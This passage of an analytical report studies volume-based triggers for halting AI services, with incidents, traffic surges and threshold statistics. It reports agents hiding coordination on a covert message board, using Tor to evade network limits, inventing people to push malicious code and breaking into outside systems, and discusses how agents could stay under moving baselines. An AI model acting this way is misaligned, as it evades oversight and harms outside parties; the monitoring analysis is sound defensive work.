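The timing is believable. The agents first got internal data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By then they had had internet access for 76 hours and had been posting on a new message board for 60, so the monitor could have missed the first day of posts and still caught them in time. The agents were also open about the board in their reasoning, which made this an unusually easy case for a monitor that reads reasoning. One agent quoted by METR called the board "a covert mailbox among agents".

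The claim is weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying this one, and it says hindsight has helped its reviews find such behaviour. Its report gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot judge how many other times the monitor would have paged the team that week. METR did not check the claim, which was outside the scope of its investigation.

Paging staff also doesn't guarantee that the activity stops. On 27 June the alarm worked and competent staff traced it to the right test, but they let the test run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, and that change may well matter more than the monitor.

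A counter of messages between agents could have been as fast, tripping about two days before the breach, but only if it had counted in the right place. Agents wrote their messages in files before the rebuild in early July and in folder names afterwards. If OpenAI had understood the first board and started counting suspicious files on the new server, the count would have stayed near zero. A monitor that reads reasoning doesn't depend on where the messages are, which is probably its greatest advantage over a narrow counter.

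OpenAI also lists "volumetric detection" among its new controls on approved network connections from its research systems, along with tools that look for intrusions and for data being smuggled out. Volumetric detection measures network traffic rather than model calls, and it is only one of several layers of control.

### Tor traffic at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident later in July, during a hacking exercise on simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the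 maintainer refused.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

Nineteen actions in about three days is roughly one every four hours. AISI had started all 122 runs itself, so the number of sessions was what it expected, and a few fake profiles and messages would hardly change a count of tool calls. The Tor alarm worked because test machines had no obvious reason to use Tor. Luck also played a part, because the agent turned to Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. If GitHub had allowed direct access, AISI might have learned of the incident much later, perhaps from a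 maintainer's complaint. AISI concedes that its general security monitoring found the traffic after the fact and that it had no system built to watch the exercise live, though it is now adding one.

Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). A separate count for each model would have shown this difference quickly, but a person or an automated system must first read an action to decide that it is out of scope.

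### Espionage and extraction on Anthropic's public service

Two campaigns that Anthropic has reported went through its ordinary service, where its gateway could count every call.

In the espionage campaign Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, attackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection to mid-September 2025. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. At the peak, the AI made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", according to Anthropic, as quoted by Fortune (2025).

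Anthropic's wording supports a rate close to three requests per second, though it is easy to misread as thousands. A trigger on total calls could have worked only at the higher rate. If a provider answered a billion calls a day, for example, it would handle about 11,600 a second. Three extra calls a second would add 0.03 percent, which nobody would notice, while three thousand would add 26 percent and trip almost any limit.

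A limit on each account might have worked better, since no person types several requests a second. But Claude Code is a tool for programmers, whose agents also work faster than people do. The attackers could also have slowed down or opened more accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and developed classifiers, a kind of content monitor, to flag similar attacks. That seems right, because the purpose of the requests was a much clearer sign of the campaign than their number.

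Counting calls suits the other campaign better. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that fraudulent accounts had extracted its models' answers on a large scale. Competitors can use such answers to train their own models. A single answer is almost useless to them, so the harm grows with the number of calls, as it does with spam. The provider again has to look for accounts that behave alike.

A pause would have been the wrong response, even though a volume count fits this kind of emergency better than any other. Closing the fraudulent accounts would have dealt with the theft from the provider, while halting the service would have cut off every honest customer as well.

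### Disclosures since October 2026

On 15 October 2026 India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, announced that AI models under test had broken into live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that the AI companies came forward in every case, and The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms* adds that they did so after internal reviews. The agents got in with passwords and keys that the organisations had left exposed. None of the victims had noticed, perhaps partly because logging in with a valid password causes no surge.

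CERT-In advises developers to stop a run automatically in any of three cases: the agent contacts an outside party's systems, it finds or uses an outside party's credentials, or it raises a stop or failure signal. None of these triggers depends on the volume of activity. They could also be described as counters with a limit of one, as could the port sweep, the odd account calls and the Tor traffic. Such a limit only works for events that should never happen in the system. On a public service, where customers' agents contact outside systems all day, CERT-In's rule would stop nearly everything.

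David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker, said on CNN that a swarm of agents had broken into a customer's systems, stolen data and encrypted all its files within 14 minutes. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) notes that Kennedy did not name the company and that nobody has confirmed the account. The company reportedly noticed about four and a half hours later, because its systems were failing and restarting. If the story is true, an hourly count of activity would probably have shown the attack only after it was over.

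The public record is thin and probably understates how well volume triggers work. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list of 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 percent named the exact model and version. Hourly counts are presumably even rarer, so most of what we know about volume comes from one unusually well-documented case. The incidents that become public are also mostly those that simple limits failed to stop, because people rarely write a report when a quota stops a runaway agent after ten minutes.

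### Stricter limits for tests

The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal research systems, so a trigger on OpenAI's public API traffic would not have counted any of the agents' calls. The Indian cases also began in the AI companies' own research and testing. AISI is an outside tester, so its calls may well have passed through the providers' gateways, but 122 runs would have been too few to stand out among those of ordinary customers.

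Testing environments need their own counters, and strict limits are easier to set there. Staff schedule the tests, so they know in advance how many sessions to expect, and some counts should be zero. A false halt also does much less harm there, because it delays an experiment instead of cutting off customers. If OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June and been wrong, it would probably have lost a few days of test results.

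## Ordinary surges that a trigger has to let pass

A provider can schedule its own tests but not the traffic customers send to its public service, and many of the sharpest rises in that traffic have harmless causes. The designer of a volume trigger must either set its limit above these rises or find another way to recognise them, and so needs to know how large they get and how long they last.

### Launches and crazes

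In late March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025) reports that in the first week 100 million new users signed up and people generated 700 million images, an average of about 1,160 a second. On 31 March, the sixth day, a million people signed up within one hour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled in a post that ChatGPT took five days to gain its first million users after its original launch (quoted in *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today*, Engadget, 2025). The sign-up rate in the busiest reported hour was therefore 120 times the average over those five days.

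OpenAI temporarily limited image generation because demand was, in Altman's words, "melting" its processors (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*). These limits resemble the lowest step of a tiered response, although OpenAI imposed them to protect its capacity.

Even if the trigger lets a launch pass, the launch makes other surges harder to detect in counts that are normally small. In an earlier illustration, 20,000 scam accounts opened on one day raised a provider's sign-ups by 20 percent. During the image launch, OpenAI averaged about 14 million sign-ups a day, so the same 20,000 accounts would have added 0.14 percent.

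Crazes also start outside the model providers. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by 5 February the site claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents. When the security company Wiz got into the site's database, it found 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site did not limit registrations, so anyone could add millions of agents with a short script.

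Registering an agent doesn't require a model call, so the 1.5 million registrations are a poor measure of how much extra work reached the providers. A count of owners would have been a much better guide to the size of the craze. But Moltbook's database also exposed the keys of all 1.5 million agents, so an outsider could have posed as any of them. Using those keys would not have changed the number of registrations.

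### Retries and loops

When a call fails, the program that sent it usually tries again. Suppose a provider normally receives 10,000 calls a second and goes down for ten minutes. If every program resends its failed call every 30 seconds until it gets an answer, 6 million calls are waiting by the end of the outage. They arrive at 200,000 a second, on top of 10,000 new ones, for a total of 21 times the normal rate. If programs give up after three retries, the rate levels off at four times normal. Many programs also wait longer after each failure, which spreads the retries over more time. Some customers switch to another provider during the outage, so that provider's call volume jumps too.

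Retries complicate the choice of what to count. Counting only answered calls misses the unanswered ones, but counting every attempt makes an ordinary outage look like a surge in activity. One solution is for programs to attach the same ID to every attempt at a call, so that the gateway can count the call once. This also helps after a false halt, when retries of the blocked calls could trip the trigger again as soon as service resumes.

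A faulty agent can get stuck in a loop, repeating a step that always fails. A quota for each agent handles this well. If the agent invoked a tool every ten seconds, the cap of 40 invocations per task in *AgentCity* would end the loop in under seven minutes. Without such quotas, a bad update to a popular agent program would be much more serious. If it started the same loop in 50,000 copies (again an illustration), they would make 18 million invocations an hour.

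Whether a loop like this is harmless depends on what the agents repeat. Rereading a missing file wastes the customer's money, but resending an order or an email affects other people and might justify a halt. In both cases, the provider would see many more invocations but no rise in new sessions.

### Daily cycles and scheduled work

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that a model-hosting platform received in the year to April 2026. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings, measured in UTC, and fell overnight and at weekends. A single limit for the whole day works badly for such a service. If, for example, traffic ranges from 4,000 calls a second before dawn to 12,000 in the afternoon, a limit 50 percent above the afternoon peak is 18,000, and traffic before dawn would have to rise to four and a half times its usual level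 to reach it. A separate baseline for each hour of the week solves most of this problem.

Scheduled jobs are harder to predict from outside. Many companies save up work, such as classifying a day's documents, and send it all at once. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that a few large clients caused most of the bursts. For one small model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 percent of the requests, and a burst on a Tuesday night coincided with a peak from one of them. A client in this data can be a whole application with many users, but a sudden rise in total requests may still mean only that one customer has started a big job.

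Ordinary use can produce the same traffic pattern as mass misuse. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, one popular model had little traffic for about two weeks, then gained many active users at around the same time. They suggest that coordinated applications or related accounts may have caused this, perhaps by splitting traffic across several accounts to stay under the platform's limits.

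Counting over a longer period doesn't reliably smooth out bursts either. *DualScale* (2026) examined seven days of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud and found large swings at every scale from seconds to hours. Separate baselines for individual models may be even less stable. *Prism* (2025) compared four traffic records from three services and found that even in the steadiest record, the set of models in use changed an average of 54 times an hour. Models with little traffic would probably set off many false alarms.

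### Growth and the expiry of fixed limits

Unlike the surges described so far, growth can continue for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, "and yet we saw 80x", according to VentureBeat. That figure is the annualised growth in revenue and usage for the first quarter, so the actual increase over those three months was roughly threefold.

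If activity multiplies by G in a year, a fixed limit at k times today's level lasts for

365 × ln k / ln G days.

Eightyfold growth in a year is about 1.2 percent a day, so activity would reach a limit set 50 percent above today's level (k = 1.5) in about 34 days. Daily peaks would probably cross it sooner, because the formula is for smooth growth.

| Growth in a year | Growth per day | Limit at 1.5 times today's level lasts | Limit at 3 times today's level lasts |
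|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (Anthropic's plan) | 0.63% | 64 days | 174 days |
| 15-fold (OpenRouter to May 2026) | 0.74% | 55 days | 148 days |
| 80-fold (Anthropic, early 2026) | 1.2% | 34 days | 92 days |

OpenRouter, in the middle row, is a routing service that passes developers' calls on to models from more than 60 providers. In late November 2025 it processed over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's whole API had averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to Aubakirova and Midha (2025) of the investment firm a16z. Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026) reports that six months later OpenRouter was running at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a year, up from a rate of roughly 100 trillion a year earlier. That is 4.1 trillion a day. Menlo also puts OpenRouter's volume at 20 to 40 percent of OpenAI's, which would mean OpenAI was processing between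 10 and 20 trillion tokens a day. That range is wide, and Menlo has invested in OpenRouter.

Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* gives a later estimate of about 250 trillion tokens a month, twice Menlo's figure. Part of the increase comes from developers moving easy and medium-difficulty work to much cheaper open-source models, where the same budget buys more tokens. A limit on tokens may therefore become outdated sooner than a limit on customers or spending.

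A fixed limit becomes too loose when a service's traffic falls. Daily requests on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, for example, peaked in late summer and autumn of 2025 and then declined. If traffic halved, a limit set 50 percent above the old level would be three times the new one.

A moving baseline avoids both problems. The limit might be 50 percent above the count at the same hour a week earlier, which allows for growth, daily cycles and weekends. But a group of agents could stay under it by growing slowly. A group that doubled every twelve days would grow by just under 50 percent a week, so it would never trip the trigger, even after it had become most of the traffic. A provider that uses a moving baseline should probably add a fixed ceiling and have staff review that ceiling every month.

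### How websites tell crowds from attacks

Website operators have a similar problem. In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a site with requests so that real visitors can't use it. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) notes that a flash crowd, a sudden rush of real visitors, can overload a site's connections and processors in much the same way.

Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, used server logs to compare flash crowds with attacks. One crowd, on a site where viewers could play along with a television show, lasted 100 minutes. The other followed the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election for 282 minutes. Based on the totals in the logs, the average request rates during these crowds were about 33 and 57 times those in the rest of the recording. The attacks included attempts to guess passwords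 and requests from computers infected with Code Red, a worm that spread between web servers.

Volume rose in both the crowds and the attacks, so it did not distinguish them. A steep start was not a reliable sign of an attack either, because the Chilean crowd reached half its peak rate within about 40 seconds. Jung and colleagues found clearer differences in who sent the requests and what they requested.

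| Feature | The two crowds | The attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that had visited the site before | 43 and 83 percent | 0 to 14 percent |
| Spread of requests or visitors | A tenth of the networks sent 60 and 90 percent of requests | In Code Red, 72 to 100 percent of the networks contained only one attacker |
| Requests per visitor | Fell as the site slowed down | Stayed regular, at three or six a minute from each network in Code Red |
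| Files requested | Many files, with a few very popular | Usually one to three files |

The first row shows the strongest difference, but it appeared only after Jung and colleagues grouped visitors by network, because most individual visitors were new in both crowds and attacks. The gap between 14 and 43 percent is wide, but it comes from only two crowds and a handful of crude attacks. A server that used this rule to decide which requests to drop would also turn away honest visitors from small networks more often, because those networks are less likely to have sent anyone before.

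Attackers adapted, and by 2005 they were increasingly using tens of thousands of hijacked computers to imitate ordinary visitors' browsing, according to *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005). *A Survey of Distributed Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses* (2020) calls such attacks extremely hard to detect because the hijacked machines may request the same content as real visitors.

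Kung, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *A Practical System for Guaranteed Access in the Presence of DDoS Attacks*, describe a system that doesn't need to tell the two apart. It gives priority to whoever has waited longest, and they prove that every visitor who follows the rules gets in within a bounded time. This solves the website's problem because the harm is the overload itself. A rogue agent that waits its turn can still do the same damage, so fair queues would help an AI provider with crazes and retries but not with most of the emergencies a volume trigger is meant to catch.

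### Which features work for agents

The history of a source is probably still the most useful feature, but it can mislead in both directions. OpenAI's chief operating officer said that more than 130 million users tried image generation in its first week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. There were 100 million sign-ups that same week, so most of these harmless users may well have been new. Agents running on stolen API keys, however, would appear under the names of long-standing customers. Checking the network as well as the account would help. An old key that suddenly sends calls from an unfamiliar network is suspicious, though much less so if the customer has just moved to another cloud host.

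A website visitor who makes requests very quickly or at fixed intervals is probably a program, but the same timing is a poor trigger for pausing agents, which are already programs. On the platform studied by Nixon and colleagues, when a user sent another request to the same model, it arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one about half the time, and within ten seconds about 80 percent of the time. Scheduled jobs also normally send requests at regular intervals.

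How clients respond to a slowdown might be more useful. An agent usually needs an answer before it can take its next step, so its call rate falls when the service slows down, as a human visitor's does. A program that keeps resending failed calls doesn't slow down. Slower responses could therefore help a provider separate retries from real work, but a rogue agent also needs answers and would slow down along with legitimate ones.

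The content of requests is the hardest feature to transfer from websites to AI models. A website can count requests for each file without learning much about the visitor. Requests to a model contain free text, so finding out what customers want means reading them, which is the job of a content monitor. A volume trigger is limited to rougher signs, such as which model the customer chose, how long the input and output were, and which tools the agent used. These are good enough to recognise a loop in which the same tool fails thousands of times, but much less useful for detecting an attacker whose agents use the command line the way any programmer's agents do.

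### Announcements, exemptions and changes in mix

Providers know about their own launches, so they can raise the limits in advance, but they may badly misjudge the size of the surge. According to Orosz, the load from ChatGPT's image generation was far higher than OpenAI had expected and prepared for, and Jung and colleagues describe web events that overwhelmed their hosts despite good planning. Raising limits before launches also doesn't help with a craze like Moltbook, which starts outside the provider.

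Announcing launches is still worthwhile if each announcement covers only the counts the launch should affect and expires on a set date. For an image launch, the provider could raise the limits on sign-ups and image requests for two weeks and leave those on tool invocations and outbound connections unchanged. A known cause can also hide a second one, as OpenAI's launch of test agents could have done before the attack on Hugging Face.

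Excluding known batch customers would remove a lot of noise. For the small Alibaba model, exempting 29 clients would leave a tenth of the traffic, so rogue activity equal to 1 percent of the original total would raise the remaining count by 10 percent. But the trigger would miss the other 90 percent of requests, and a thief would most want the keys to the exempt accounts, because many extra calls can go unnoticed in a large customer's traffic. Exemptions would work less well for one of the reasoning models that Xiang and colleagues studied, where the top ten clients sent only about half of the requests.

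A better option is to take the largest customers out of the total and give each its own baseline. Xiang and colleagues found that these customers' request rates fluctuated a lot, but that other features, such as the typical length of inputs and outputs, were fairly stable. So the baseline for a large customer should rely more on the kind of calls it makes than on their number. An unusually big batch of the customer's usual work would then not stand out, but a thief who used its key for a different kind of work might.

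The same idea applies to the whole service. Daily cycles and steady growth change total traffic more than its mix, so a trigger that trips only when both change would ignore much of this variation. Some ordinary surges do change the mix. In Alibaba's data, one client increased its traffic about nine hours into the day, and image input jumped while text stayed level. The trigger would let that pass if the total barely changed, but the launch of image generation in ChatGPT probably changed both and would have tripped it.

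The mix also drifts over time. On the platform studied by Nixon and colleagues, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 within a year, so a baseline for the mix needs regular updates. A trigger that requires both a rise in the total and a change in the mix could also miss an emergency that looks like more of the usual work. For example, a wave of scam messages written through ordinary chat sessions could raise the total by half and leave the mix almost unchanged.

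## Setting the threshold

A baseline gives the expected count for each hour, but the actual count will almost never match it exactly, so a designer also has to decide how far above the baseline the count may rise before the trigger fires. For example, a trigger might check once an hour how many agents are running on a platform like Anthropic's internal one, where about 30,000 normally run. The arithmetic below uses this example, and all its spreads, limits and emergency rates are invented.

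### From a count to a score

The first step is to forecast the number of agents for the coming hour from the same hour in earlier weeks, recent growth and any announced launches. Suppose the forecast is 30,000 and the actual count is 31,800. Whether the extra 1,800 agents are unusual depends on how far off such forecasts usually are.

Statisticians measure this with the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of a miss. If the misses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two thirds are smaller than one standard deviation. Let it be 5 percent of the forecast here, or 1,500 agents. The hour's score is then

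x = (count − forecast) / standard deviation = 1,800 / 1,500 = 1.2.

Measuring a surge in standard deviations allows the same rule to work at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m., and on platforms of different sizes. On a public service with 5 million sessions, a standard deviation of 5 percent is 250,000 sessions.

A provider has to measure how much its own activity varies and shouldn't assume that a larger service is steadier. If 5 million sessions started and stopped independently, their total would typically vary by about its square root, 2,236 sessions or 0.04 percent. The real variation would almost certainly be much larger, because customers react to the same holidays, outages and product releases.

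The designer then chooses a limit for the score and replays the rule on past data. At each hour of the replay, the forecast may use only what the provider knew at the time. Staff look up the cause of each trip to count the false halts per year. They can also add a simulated emergency to the same data, such as 1,200 extra agents from a random hour onward, and measure how long the trigger takes to trip.

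### A cap, a limit on the score, and a running total

The simplest rule is a fixed cap, say 45,000 agents. It is easy to understand, and agents can't shift it by changing their behaviour. But in a normal hour an emergency would have to add 15,000 agents to reach the cap, and even more at night, when fewer are running. Ordinary growth also soon makes any cap out of date.

A limit on the score rises and falls with the forecast. A common choice is three standard deviations, which in the illustration means a 15 percent rise, or 4,500 extra agents on the internal platform and 750,000 extra sessions on the public service. This rule applies to each hour separately, so if 1,500 rogue agents ran for a day, the count might be suspiciously high for most of that day without passing the limit in any single hour.

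A cumulative sum adds up this weaker evidence. In the notation of Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, each new score x(t) updates a running total S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The trigger trips when the total, S, passes h. Subtracting k every hour keeps normal ups and downs from accumulating. The rule resets S to zero whenever it would go negative, so that a long quiet period doesn't delay the trigger in a later emergency. The best k for catching a lasting rise is half the size of the rise. For a rise of one standard deviation, k is therefore 0.5, and h is commonly set to 5.

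Here is one possible run of ten hours after 1,500 rogue agents appear on the internal platform, starting from S = 0.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 32,100 | 30,300 | 32,700 | 31,350 | 29,550 | 33,150 | 31,800 | 30,900 | 32,100 | 32,850 |
| x | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

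The highest score is 2.1, so a limit of three would never have been reached. In hour 5 the count is below the forecast. The cumulative sum, S, exceeds its limit in hour 10. Responders can also use it to estimate when the problem began, by taking the first hour after S was last at zero.

A volume trigger only needs to look for rises, so it can use a one-sided cumulative sum. *XCHART Statement* (1999), from the software company SAS Institute, lists 931 readings between false alarms for a one-sided scheme with these settings, or 39 days of hourly readings. Textbooks often give a figure of about 465 readings, or 19 days, but that is for a two-sided scheme, which also looks for falls. Either version takes 10.4 readings on average to catch a rise of one standard deviation.

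The next table compares the two rules. The cumulative sum figures come from SAS, and the figures for the three-standard-deviation limit follow from the normal distribution.

| Extra agents on 30,000 | Rise | Hours until a limit of 3 trips | Hours until the cumulative sum trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 0 | 741 | 931 |
| 750 | 2.5% | 161 | 38 |
| 1,500 | 5% | 44 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 10% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
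| 4,500 | 15% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 6,000 | 20% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects small rises much faster than the simple limit and large ones slightly slower. It would take about 15 hours to detect 1,200 agents, the size of the group on OpenAI's message board, while the simple limit would take about 72. Bourazas recommends running both rules together, which seems sensible here, though the total number of false alarms would be close to the sum of the two rules' false alarms. The simple limit would produce about 12 a year and the cumulative sum about nine.

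### Why real false alarms are more frequent

The time between false alarms varies widely around its average. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, simulated a cumulative sum with an average of 370 readings between false alarms, and half of the runs had one within 255 readings. A month without a false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the limit is right. Even a year without one isn't conclusive, because a trigger that averages three false alarms a year has a 5 percent chance of producing none in a given year, if the alarms are independent.

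The tables also assume that each hour's forecast error is unrelated to the previous hour's. AI traffic very likely breaks this assumption, since busy hours tend to follow one another. Bourazas gives an example in which half of each deviation carries over to the next reading, and a cumulative sum that should run for 200 readings between false alarms runs for only 38. With hourly checks, that is a day and a half instead of eight days. The usual remedy is to predict each count partly from the most recent counts and test only the prediction error. But in a real emergency the prediction also rises, which makes the error smaller. In the illustration, catching 1,500 rogue agents would take nearly 30 hours instead of ten.

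Misjudging the spread is an even more serious error. If the true standard deviation is 10 percent instead of the assumed 5, every score is twice as large as it should be. According to the SAS tables, the cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 then produces a false alarm every 27 hours instead of every 39 days. The simple limit would trip about 585 times a year instead of 12.

The normal distribution is probably the weakest assumption. It makes very large misses almost impossible, but launches, crazes and retries can cause them in real traffic. The following comparison uses a distribution with the same standard deviation but more extreme values (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

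| Limit, in standard deviations | False alarms if misses are normal | False alarms with more extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 a year | 61 a year |
| 6 | 1 in about 116,000 years | 8 a year |

A designer who set the limit at six and read the middle column would expect no false halts. Designers should therefore set the limit by replaying past data, and use the normal tables only for a first guess.

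Each additional counter adds false alarms. A provider that tests 20 counts every hour at three standard deviations should expect 236 false alarms a year. To get back to 12 in total, it would have to raise each limit to about 3.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 19 percent rise in the count. Checking every minute instead of every hour multiplies the number of tests by 60, although many of the extra alarms would belong to the same surge because neighbouring minutes are so alike.

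Counts close to zero need a different calculation, because a bell curve fits them badly. For random events that normally happen twice an hour, such as blocked connections, Bourazas gives a version of the cumulative sum that uses the raw count. If the designer wants to catch a rise from λ₀ to λ₁ events an hour, then

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀),

and for a rise from two to six, k is 3.6. Events that should never happen need no statistics, since their limit is simply one.

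Raising h seems to make false alarms much rarer while adding little delay. Going from 5 to 6 lengthens the average interval between false alarms from 39 days to 106 and delays the detection of 1,500 rogue agents by only two hours. An approximation that Bourazas quotes suggests that h = 10 would give one false alarm in about 16 years and a delay of 20 hours.

Real surges in use also cause false alarms, which makes that trade-off less attractive than it would be if random noise were the only cause. Suppose a popular release raises the count by 20 percent for six hours. The score is 4, so S grows by 3.5 an hour and passes 10 in the third hour. If the forecast misses six such surges a year, the trigger will cause about six false halts a year, whether h is 5 or 10. A higher h removes the false halts caused by noise, but those caused by real surges remain until the designer improves the forecast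 or finds a count that ordinary surges don't affect.

### How many trips would be real

Even a fairly accurate trigger will mostly trip for nothing if emergencies are rare enough. The share of trips that are real is

(emergencies per year × share caught) / (emergencies per year × share caught + false trips per year).

If an emergency occurs once every ten years, and a trigger catches half of them but also trips falsely six times a year, it would trip an average of 6.05 times a year. Of those trips, 0.05, or 0.8 percent, would be for real emergencies. Staff would see about 120 false halts for every real one.

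| Emergencies | Share caught | False trips | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years | 50% | 6 a year | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10 years | 100% | 6 a year | 1.6% |
| 1 a year | 50% | 6 a year | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10 years | 50% | 1 a year | 4.8% |
| 1 a year | 50% | 1 a year | 33% |
| 1 in 10 years | 50% | 1 in 20 years | 50% |

Catching every emergency would only double the share of trips that are real. Reducing false trips would raise it far more, but for the share to reach 50 percent, false trips would have to become as rare as real ones. No provider could check that they were that rare, because none has 20 years of data on AI agents.

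A trigger that is wrong 99 percent of the time could still be worth having if a real halt prevents enough damage. At 120 false halts for each real one, the trigger breaks even when a real halt saves 120 times what a false one costs. If a false halt costs customers and the provider $10 million, a real one would have to prevent $1.2 billion of damage. Some of the emergencies people worry about would do more damage than that. But a halt might prevent only part of it, and staff who have seen a hundred false halts would be tempted to switch the service back on without checking carefully. An alert that only wakes an engineer costs perhaps a few hundred dollars, so it would easily be worth having at the same odds.

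Adding a second, independent signal may be a more realistic way to make the trigger usable than raising the limit. Suppose a halt also requires a content monitor to confirm the trip, and the monitor confirms 90 percent of real trips and 2 percent of false ones. False halts then fall from six a year to 0.12, the share of emergencies caught falls from 50 to 45 percent, and 27 percent of halts are now real. This works only if the two signals fail for different reasons. A viral product that brings in millions of new users may well also bring in odd prompts, and the monitor would then confirm too many false trips.

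Nobody knows the emergency rate. For a public service, one in ten years is a guess, because there is hardly any record. The rate appears higher in developers' internal tests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI all reported in 2026 that agents under test had acted against outside parties. With three such events a year and the other inputs unchanged, 20 percent of trips would be real emergencies. That adds to the case for stricter limits on test systems.

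### Flags from a monitor that reads content

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has reviewed 610 agent sessions flagged by a detector that uses much more information than counts. The detector reads the whole sequence of a session, including the user's request, the tool calls and their results, and looks mainly for people using agents for cyber misuse.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
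| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92% |

At most 8 percent of the flags were real, even counting every unresolved case as real. Most of the false ones came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector's confidence poorly predicted which flags were real. Reviewers had to find out who had asked for the work and whether that person was allowed to.

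This is a vendor's sample of its own internal data. The detector chose the sessions, so the review doesn't measure how much the detector missed, and Snowflake does not present the result as the accuracy to expect in production. The 3.4 percent also isn't directly comparable with the 0.8 percent above, because Snowflake's confirmed cases included blocked attempts and agents going somewhat beyond their instructions, which are surely far more common than emergencies. But a volume trigger would have to detect those rarer emergencies from a count alone, without the context that reviewers needed, so it would be surprising if it did better.

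### A volume-based warning for the flash crash

The nearest thing to a tested volume trigger comes from finance. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, proposed a measure called VPIN (volume-synchronised probability of informed trading). They claimed that in the hours and days before the crash of 6 May 2010, it had captured a growing risk that firms offering to buy and sell would keep losing money to better-informed traders and withdraw from the market.

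VPIN measures how one-sided trading is. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, each about a fiftieth of an average day's trading, and estimates how much of each was buying and how much was selling. In a bucket of 40,000 contracts with 25,000 bought and 15,000 sold, the imbalance is 10,000, or 0.25 of the bucket. VPIN is the average of this fraction over the last 50 buckets. Its inventors later suggested that regulators could halt trading when VPIN rose above 90 percent of its past values.

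Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt VPIN from trading records. It rose through the day to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had been higher on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month, and it reached its record high only after the crash. A halt triggered at 0.53 would also have stopped the market on those 26 days.

They also found a mechanical reason for the late peak. The original version of VPIN labelled all trading in a minute as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. When trading is slow, a bucket covers many minutes, and their labels partly cancel out. During the crash, trading was so heavy that a bucket filled in under a minute, got a single label and counted as completely one-sided, no matter who was buying or selling. VPIN therefore rose largely because volume did, and anyone could have measured volume directly.

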